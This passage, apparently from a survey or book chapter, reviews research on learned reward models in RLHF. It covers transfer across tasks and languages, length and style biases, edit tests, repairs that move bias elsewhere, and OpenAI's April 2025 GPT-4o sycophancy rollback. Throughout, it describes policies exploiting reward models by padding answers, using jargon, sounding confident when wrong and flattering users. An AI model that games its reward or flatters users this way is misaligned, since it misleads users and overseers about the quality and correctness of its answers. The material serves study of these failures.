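Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on a new task, though only as evaluators. The models, trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries, scored summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The 1.3-billion-parameter model matched labellers' choices 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so on this measure the larger model did almost as well as another person would.

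The team ran the finished Reddit policy on news articles, rather than training a policy on news with these rewards. The summaries were almost as good as those from a model of the same size tuned on news, despite being about half as long. A tuned language policy's skill can thus transfer to a new task by itself, which weakens the old argument that only the reward will transfer. Summarising a news story calls for much the same behaviour as summarising a Reddit post, whereas in Ng and Russell's setting a change of road made the policy's actions wrong.

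Reward models can transfer less well to a new kind of preference than to new text. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested them on kinds of preference they hadn't learned from, within the broad areas of helpfulness and harmlessness. A stronger language model learned from a weaker one's labels, to imitate people supervising more capable systems. Keeping only the labels the weaker model was confident about greatly improved the reward model on the safety dataset used for training but made it worse on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons but didn't guarantee a gain for every pair of datasets. So even when used as a judge, a reward model may fail to transfer from one collection of safety preferences to another.

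Transfer between languages has gone better, in both jobs. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested summarisation in six languages, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They also tested dialogue in three languages, but used just best-of-N because reinforcement learning didn't work on that dataset. Native or advanced speakers checked some of the language pairs and, in the best cases, preferred the improved model's answers to the original's more than 70% of the time. With a language model as judge, best-of-N using a reward model from another language won 58.8% of summarisation comparisons against the original model, averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model on them gave 57.5%.

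A reward model from another language sometimes even beat one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that each reward model overvalues certain words in its own language. A Spanish policy could then exploit a Spanish reward model by using those words more often, but would have little chance to use the English words that an English reward model overvalues. As a check, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model and text shared a language and 63% when they didn't, a very small difference in the expected direction.

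This explanation conflicts with the idea that a closer match between reward model and policy is always better. An unfamiliar reward model may be harder to exploit, as well as less able to tell the policy's answers apart. But Wu and colleagues changed only the language. Every policy and reward model came from the multilingual model mT5-XL in summarisation and from a small version of PaLM 2 in dialogue, so the successful transfer is compatible with a lineage effect. English was usually among the best source languages, but neither features of the languages nor the policy's drift from its starting point fully explained which language pairs worked. It was more practical to choose a source language that had worked well for other target languages.

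## Length as a driver of learned reward

Wu and colleagues could predict most of the variation in a reward model's scores from word counts. An answer's total length is an even cruder feature, and it is the best-studied shortcut in learned rewards. From 2020 onwards, several teams noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly blamed the training algorithm. If the reward model itself scores longer text higher regardless of content, any new policy trained on that reward can get a higher reward by padding its answers.

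### How much of the reward came from longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on three public datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions.
- Stack has pairs of answers from technical forums on StackExchange, of which the team used 100,000. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in a dialogue. No person judged these. A language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one of them worse.

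For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, both built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token bins, and compared the average rewards within each bin. If PPO had improved the content, a 110-token answer should score higher after PPO than a 110-token answer did before. Any reward gain that disappears when answers of similar length are compared came from longer answers.

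They also trained policies without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, regardless of content. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, compared the answers from each method with the starting policy's answers.

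| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a drift penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%. Stack's figure may be high because its starting answers were already near the maximum allowed length, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

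The results for the length-only policies are more damaging, because a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did only about as well as a formula that counts tokens. A win rate of 58% is therefore weak evidence that the reward model had learned what makes an answer good. But the simulated judges didn't simply favor longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

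### Remedies in 2023, and the easy examples

The team tried four changes to PPO: a stronger drift penalty, dropping answers over a certain length, subtracting a length penalty, and rescaling the reward. Answers usually got shorter than under ordinary PPO, but in every run that worked they were still longer than the starting policy's. Rescaling did best on WebGPT, where it cut answers from 230 tokens to 128 and the policy still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. It worked on RLCD, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

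These results pointed to the reward model as the main source, so the team changed the data used to train it. One method, balancing, discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the reward model had learned almost nothing without length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

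To find out why reward models still favored longer answers after the data was balanced by length, researchers trained them for five passes through the data and recorded how far each preferred answer scored above its rejected partner. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the models learned little from them. In most of the pairs they ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was longer. When they were confidently wrong, the preferred answer was nearly always the shorter one. The models seem to have learned to favor length from a fairly small set of easy examples and then applied that rule to the rest.

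Training only on the half of the data that was hardest for the model didn't fix this. The correlation was still 0.67 on WebGPT (down from 0.72) and 0.57 on RLCD. Adding pairs in which an on-topic answer beats a good answer to a different question lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy. However, the resulting policy did worse than ordinary PPO on RLCD.

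A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. Unlike the others, a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Testing for a length shortcut

The correlation between length and reward can be calculated across all answers or separately for each prompt, and the two results can have opposite signs. Suppose two answers to a question about a capital city have 10 and 20 tokens and score 2 and 1, while two explanations of inflation have 200 and 300 tokens and score 8 and 7. The correlation across all four answers is 0.91, even though the shorter answer to each prompt scores higher.

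The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for training, because a policy can choose between answers but not between prompts. The pooled figure also depends on each prompt's arbitrary constant, so the jump from 2 to 8 may mean nothing. Singhal and colleagues reported within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 for their ordinary reward models, averaged over sets of eight answers.

Another test compares the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer answer. Suppose labellers judged 300 pairs and preferred the longer answer in 180, so this rule is right 60% of the time. Two reward models, A and B, each agree with the labellers on 210 pairs.

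| | Longer answer preferred (180 pairs) | Shorter answer preferred (120 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer | 180 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 60% |
| Model A | 162 (90%) | 48 (40%) | 70% |
| Model B | 126 (70%) | 84 (70%) | 70% |
| Perfect judge of quality | 160 (89%) | 80 (67%) | 80% |

The longer answer is preferred in 60% of the pairs in this dataset, so a reported accuracy of 70% is only ten points better than always picking the longer answer. This correlation doesn't prove that either reward model uses length. Model A picks the longer answer in 234 of the 300 pairs and model B in 162, a difference that only shows up when the pairs are split by whether the preferred answer is the longer one.

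The 60% also does not prove that labellers liked length for its own sake. The last row assumes that the longer answer really is better in 200 pairs and that labellers make random mistakes in one pair in five. They would then mark the longer answer as better in 160 + 20 = 180 pairs, as observed. A reward that judged quality perfectly and ignored length would still look more accurate in the pairs where labellers chose the longer answer.

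In the real datasets, picking the longer answer matched the preference label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. WebGPT's labels had the weakest bias towards length, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score. A correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply, so this doesn't show that the reward model amplified the bias in its labels. If a reward model has learned little else, even a small bonus for length will dominate its scores.

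Matching answers by length, as the 20-token bins did, removes the effect of length from the comparison, but it also removes the value of any content that makes an answer longer. If training teaches a policy to add a useful warning, its answers move into a longer bin and the comparison attributes the improvement to length. So the 2% on WebGPT doesn't mean that the other 98% was padding.

### Reward models since 2023

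All of those numbers come from 2023 models with 7 billion parameters and from datasets that nobody had cleaned for length. Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. One was the Skywork model that Amazon used, with a length penalty, for Rufus-Air. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they had a language model write a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171.

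None of the five models preferred the correct answer equally often in both versions, as a reward model that ignores length should. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance when the answers were concise but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. On ordinary requests, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. This isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, which came from different prompts and policies, but it suggests a much weaker effect.

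### Whether people want longer answers

People often want longer answers, so rewarding length isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who asks how a vaccine works, for example, may well prefer three paragraphs to one sentence. Singhal and colleagues accepted that optimising for length could be legitimate, since longer answers may be more informative. If so, a reward model whose scores didn't correlate with length would misrepresent people's preferences.

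Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, concede in their limitations section that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. They leave open whether the true correlation between preference and length is zero. But their method trains the reward towards zero correlation with a fitted length effect, which amounts to assuming that the true correlation is zero.

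Their main evidence of a shortcut is open to the same doubt. In their test data, which came from Anthropic's comparisons, labellers preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them on 81% of those pairs and 57% of the rest. But if the longer answer was really better in 70% of pairs and labellers made random mistakes in 30%, they would also prefer the longer answer 58% of the time, and a perfect judge of quality would agree with them on 84% of those pairs and 50% of the rest. The gap alone therefore can't distinguish a biased reward model from a good one tested against careless labellers' choices.

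The best reply to the objection is to test the effect of length with the content held fixed. Fein and colleagues say they want length to have no effect when correctness is the same, "not global length neutrality". A reward may favour a longer answer because it explains more, but padding a correct answer shouldn't change whether it beats an incorrect one. By that standard, both the old and the new reward models have a fault, whatever people think about length in general. The standard is harder to apply to advice or essays, because nobody can be sure that lengthening an answer leaves its quality unchanged.

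A single weight on length can't be right for every prompt. The harmlessness reward model understandably favoured short answers, and the helpfulness ones understandably favoured long answers. Someone who asks for a capital city gains nothing from a second paragraph. A positive weight that suits WebGPT's open questions would therefore transfer poorly to a different mix of prompts, even if it described the original labellers' preferences accurately.

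### Penalties, separate outputs and fitted corrections

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models this bias as a constant times the number of tokens. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that such a penalty reduced length only modestly over repeated rounds of preference training.

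A fixed penalty also assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues plotted reward against length and found that average reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. If the bias is 1 point at 100 tokens and stays at 1 point for longer responses, a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens cancels it exactly at 100 tokens but subtracts 3 points too many at 400 tokens.

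Other repairs train a second output to absorb the length effect, then discard it. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a full-sized reward model and a much smaller one to jointly fit the labellers' choices. They gave the small model noisy input and a higher learning rate so that it would pick up only crude patterns such as length. Only the large model supplied the reward for PPO. In one set of runs, this made answers 15% shorter than ordinary PPO did, though still 14% longer than the starting policy's. Human judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. This is some of the more direct evidence that people hadn't wanted all the extra length, although Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples and say their method may not remove the bias completely.

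Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used one network with two outputs. The sum of the outputs is trained to predict the labellers' choices, while additional training terms push one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared quality scores at each answer length. At a given length, a length penalty gave better quality than the ordinary reward, and ODIN gave better quality than either.

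Zhao and colleagues instead fit a curve relating length to reward. A small network learns to predict the reward from an answer's length alone, and the reward model learns to fit the preferences while staying uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. For the last two columns, each reward model chose the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with the starting policy's. A statistical correction adjusts for GPT-4's own preference for length.

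| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Corrected win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Overall accuracy stayed at about 70% for all four. The fitted curve also had the highest win rate before the correction, 76.4% against 73.8% for the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a higher win rate with shorter ones is some evidence that the ordinary model's preference for length was harmful.

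Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in trained reward models without retraining them. They averaged a network's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed that component before the network calculated its score. The average within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the modified models chose the best of 64 answers to ordinary requests, quality improved for four of the five models.

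The problem can involve more than length. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with reward models that grade individual steps in mathematics, combines a length penalty with a network that learns to detect redundant phrasing and wordy transitions.

### When a repair moves the problem

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Skywork reward, with and without a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less well whether the answer was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and training without the penalty caused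 none of this damage.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as the policy replacing one shortcut with another. Hedging uses tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the length penalty and the reward model both discourage it. The lower accuracy might have a simpler cause, such as shorter responses leaving less room for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also covers only one policy and one reward model.

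They also tested a published correction that estimates the length effect from a curve through many answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, but length preferences remained within prompts. All four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction, whichever direction they had favoured then. On mathematics problems, the correction left all five models favouring longer answers.

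Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair of a reward model from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test answers the same and changes only the starting policy. With one policy the repair succeeds, with another it shifts the bias to a different feature, and with another it overcorrects. The benchmark score is identical each time because it doesn't depend on the starting policy.

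None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend testing a repaired reward on at least two starting policies of different lineage, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. A developer who downloads a reward model advertised as free of length bias would have to repeat those tests with their own policy.

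## Edited-answer tests for style, formatting and flattery

To test a reward model for bias, researchers edit one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's score changes. They have done this with formatting, jargon, hedging and flattery. Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by padding correct solutions to mathematics problems. Padding doesn't make a correct solution wrong, so they didn't have to decide how long a good answer should be.

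People like some of these features too, so a change in the score isn't always a fault. An edit test therefore needs a standard for how the score should change. Published tests use either correctness or people's choices between the two versions.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Answers full of technical terms may score well because experts wrote them. A correlation between jargon and reward is therefore weak evidence that a reward model favours jargon itself. Comparing the scores of a single answer before and after an edit avoids this problem, but the editor is usually another language model, which rarely changes only one thing.

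Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote each answer twice to separate the effect of a feature such as jargon from the effect of other changes made during editing. Suppose a plain answer scores 3.0 and GPT-4o's jargon-filled version scores 3.4. The gain could come from the jargon, or from a clumsy sentence that GPT-4o also tidied. GPT-4o then rewrites the jargon-filled version in plain language. If the result scores 3.3, the jargon added only 0.1 and most of the gain came from the tidying. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. This cancels the effect of changes GPT-4o makes in every rewrite, but not side effects specific to one of the two instructions.

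### When the wrong answer is better presented

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used correctness as their standard. They built about 1,300 pairs of right and wrong answers, most of them written by the same language model, GPT-4o, so that a reward model couldn't pass by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Each safety pair contained a refusal and an answer, and the refusal counted as correct only when the request was harmful.

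GPT-4o then put each answer into three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. The wrong answer scored 4.66 when it ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

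Every right answer can be paired with every wrong one, in any combination of styles. The table gives accuracy for four of the models Liu and colleagues tested. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Reward model | Right answer has the fuller style | Same style | Wrong answer has the fuller style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
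| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A reward model that followed style alone would score 100%, 50% and 0% in the three columns, and one that ignored style would score the same in all three. Skywork's model falls between the two. It scores close to 50% in the last column, so the advantage of a fuller style roughly cancels the disadvantage of being wrong. SOLAR, by contrast, does better when the right answer is the plainer one.

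The 46.6% in the paper's abstract is the score of the model with the highest overall accuracy, though the abstract gives it as an average for state-of-the-art models. Seven of the top twenty models scored above 50%. The results are from October 2024, so they cover an earlier generation of reward models.

The last column measures more than presentation. In the factual questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the long wrong ones more than 400, so a long answer with one mistake may still contain much true and useful information. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people which they would prefer. This problem is smaller in mathematics and code, because a wrong solution is of little use however much explanation comes with it. Even so, when the wrong answer had the fuller style, Skywork's accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

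Scoring style separately from correctness didn't solve the problem either. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only in the safety pairs. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues also tested the implicit rewards of DPO-tuned models, which compare a tuned model's probabilities with those of its reference model. These rewards beat separate reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets. Without the reference model, they did worse than the separate reward models on all four and fell below 50% on two. A developer who kept only the tuned policy would therefore have lost much of the reward's usefulness.

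Across a few reward models with matching PPO-trained policies, RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tests. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21. The abstract calls RM-Bench's correlation strong, but with so few reward models it could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Reward models and people on the same edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge the same edited pairs that the reward models scored. They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, with 100 questions for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the version with more of the feature.

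| Feature added to the answer | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List-like structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | Similar to people or slightly lower | About 50% |

People share the reward models' strongest preference, which is for structured answers, so it would be a mistake to count it as a shortcut. The reward models did err on jargon. They scored the jargon-filled version higher slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favor jargon, but they lacked people's clear preference against it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half the jargon pairs, and choices made independently at these rates would disagree on about 49%. Knowing which answer people preferred in a particular pair therefore would not have helped predict the reward models'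 choice.

Formatting may partly explain the vagueness result. In the paper's example, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a bulleted list with a heading for each point. If many of the vague answers were formatted this way, the reward models may have been responding to the layout.

A reward model can match people's average and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. On the flattery pairs, reward models and people each chose the agreeable version about half the time, but they differed on 40.6% of pairs. Some of that reflects disagreement among the human judges. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the flattery pairs and about 16% of the length pairs. No reward model could agree with every judge on the remaining pairs, and a majority vote hides how divided the judges were.

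Prompted chat models did worse than the trained reward models on flattery. As judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Much of the evidence that a reward improves a policy comes from language-model judges like these, which could score a more flattering policy as a better one.

To find the source of the reward models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer had a list-like structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%, so the reward models' near-indifference to jargon is close to what training on this data would produce. Jargon in real answers often comes with expertise, and the edits removed that connection. The training labels can't easily explain the result for length. Longer answers were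 not favoured in the sample overall, but in the edited pairs length had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward models' choices and −0.09 with people's.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on these new pairs. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for jargon to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%, and the preference for length to 45.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by less than one point. The same method slightly increased disagreement with people on structure and flattery, where the reward models were already at or below the human rate, though with 100 pairs per feature those increases could be noise. The researchers didn't train any policy on the repaired rewards, so a policy might still find another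 feature to exploit, as happened with the length penalty that made answers overconfident.

### Hedging and agreement in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models for a bias against hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. A good reward model should score an unhedged correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer.

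Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the Llama-based Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 chose a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The Skywork model that Amazon used for Rufus-Air did so 47.1% of the time. A policy trained on either model's reward would learn to sound sure whether or not its answers were right.

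The team used the same repair as for length, except that it removed a "hedging direction" from the network's internal activations. The penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared in all five models. On questions a reward model could answer correctly, it still scored the direct version higher, as it should.

The right strength for the repair varied between models. In another test, the team attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked that answer from the options. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Amazon's choice of reward model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. The Llama-based model's preference for confident statements evidently carried some information about correctness,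 which the repair removed along with the bias.

The accuracy of all five models also changed when the researchers moved the correct option to a different place in a list, and the four newer models favoured the first option over the last. The repair reduced this sensitivity to order in some models and made little difference in others.

Agreement with the user proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favoured agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. Amazon's model had the lowest rate, while a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed 58% of the time. When the suggestion was right, the newer models agreed with it 84% to nearly 100% of the time.

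Fein's test measures something different from Bharadwaj's, so its worse-looking result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier-cited finding that reward models favored flattery no more than people did. Bharadwaj's test adds an agreeable tone to replies about matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. Fein's team tested whether a reward model favors agreement over factual accuracy, but didn't measure how often people would do the same.

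Removing an "agreement direction" did not reliably reduce harmful agreement without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. It cut one model's agreement with wrong suggestions on general reasoning tasks from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised another's in mathematics from 75.6% to 88.7%. Users are often right, so it is reasonable for a reward model to treat a suggestion as evidence. The fault is giving that evidence too much weight when the model could have worked out the answer without it.

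### The style of familiar models

Reward models learn mostly from answers written by a handful of popular language models, so Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned to recognise those models' styles. For 4,800 answers by 24 language models, they calculated how much probability each of ten language models assigns to the text, compared with the other nine. An answer counts as close to a model's style if it is unusually probable under that model. They then checked whether answers closer to a given style ranked higher or lower by reward.

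The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues square the correlations to estimate roughly how much of the variation in ranking is associated with style, though they offer this only as a heuristic. The estimate is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for some individual language models. A familiar style can lower the reward as well as raise it.

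Nobody rewrote the same content in another model's style for this test, so it isn't an edit test. The correlations could partly reflect quality, because a good answer may be more probable under a good language model. The finding is compatible with the poor results when a reward model and policy have different lineages, but an average of 1% is weak evidence that style is the main cause. The researchers didn't expect removing a single direction to fix the effect, because style is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

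### Edits that change the meaning

A reward model that had learned only surface features should fail when an edit changes the meaning and little else. Stiennon and colleagues tested this in their 2020 work on summarisation, using small edits that improved a summary's meaning. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 79.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% for their 6.7-billion-parameter model and 84.1% for people. The larger model was about as sensitive to these details as a person, at least for the Reddit summaries it was trained on.

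That seems at odds with the Schrödinger example, where changing a crucial word moved the score by 0.01. One likely reason is that a reward model can check a summary against the original post, but recognizing that Schrödinger's cat isn't about entanglement requires some knowledge of physics. Even so, the reward models in RM-Bench's top twenty picked the right answer between 65% and 75% of the time when both answers had the same style, well above chance.

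*Personalized RewardBench* provides another test of content. It uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of what that user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The reward models were given the question and the answers but no information about the user. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model still chose the answer written for the user 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject. The paper also reports finding no stylistic shortcut that reward models could exploit in these pairs. If that is right, the models' above-chance accuracy must come from content.

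It needn't come from knowledge of anyone's personal preferences, though. The paper's human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, although the paper describes the two answers as differing only in how well they suit the user. A reward model could have picked up that difference in helpfulness. The paper suggests that what one user wants often overlaps with what most people want. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, achieved the best result, 75.9%, but it had also written the answers, which is a slight concern.

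Giving the reward models the user's past questions made their choices worse. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. So the reward models could make some use of a person's preferences when these were stated, but couldn't infer them from the past questions alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

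A flaw in a reward can affect a very large number of people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

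OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Other changes, including how the model used memory and recent data, may have contributed. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the new signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

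Before release, the new model did well in offline evaluations, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released it. In its first statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The thumbs-up ratings recorded users' real approval, so this failure differs from that of a reward model that scores long answers higher than people do. The new signal may have represented users' immediate reactions quite accurately. OpenAI decided that those reactions were the wrong thing to optimise, a judgement about values that could not have come from comparing the reward with the ratings.

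The episode also shows that a well-tested reward model may not have the same effect in a new mix of signals. The primary signal had kept flattery under control in earlier updates, and it may not have changed. But it was no longer enough when OpenAI combined it with other signals, even though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

### Heuristics or preferences

For some features, it is fair to say that reward models learn heuristics rather than preferences. People disliked the padding and jargon in Bharadwaj's edited answers, but the reward models didn't score them lower. Nor would anyone want a confident wrong answer to score above a hedged correct one. But this description doesn't fit the whole reward. A network that followed only surface features couldn't have come within two points of people on the summary edits, and favoring structured answers would be a heuristic only if people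 didn't favor them too.

In answers that nobody has optimised, jargon and confidence may be reasonable signs of expertise and correctness, and a reward model that uses them can agree with people on most such answers. Once a policy trains on the reward, it can use jargon and sound confident without being expert or correct. A small error in how the reward model weights these signs then matters more than its average accuracy suggests. In the Schrödinger example, adding seven words about paradox raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, while correcting the physics would raise it by 0.01.

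## Inspecting reward models for the values they encode

An edit test checks a reward model for a suspected bias. Researchers have also examined reward models without a particular fault in mind, by mapping which parts of an input affect the score, scoring every possible one-word answer to a question, and searching the network's internal activations for features a person can interpret.

### A grid-world reward that followed the wrong rule

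Stuart Russell co-wrote a 2000 paper that described the reward as the most succinct definition of a task. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argued that a reward should also be easier to understand than a policy. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city knows the driver is going to the airport even though they can't predict the turns. The three researchers expected the difference to grow because they thought agents' methods would become more complicated faster than people's goals would.

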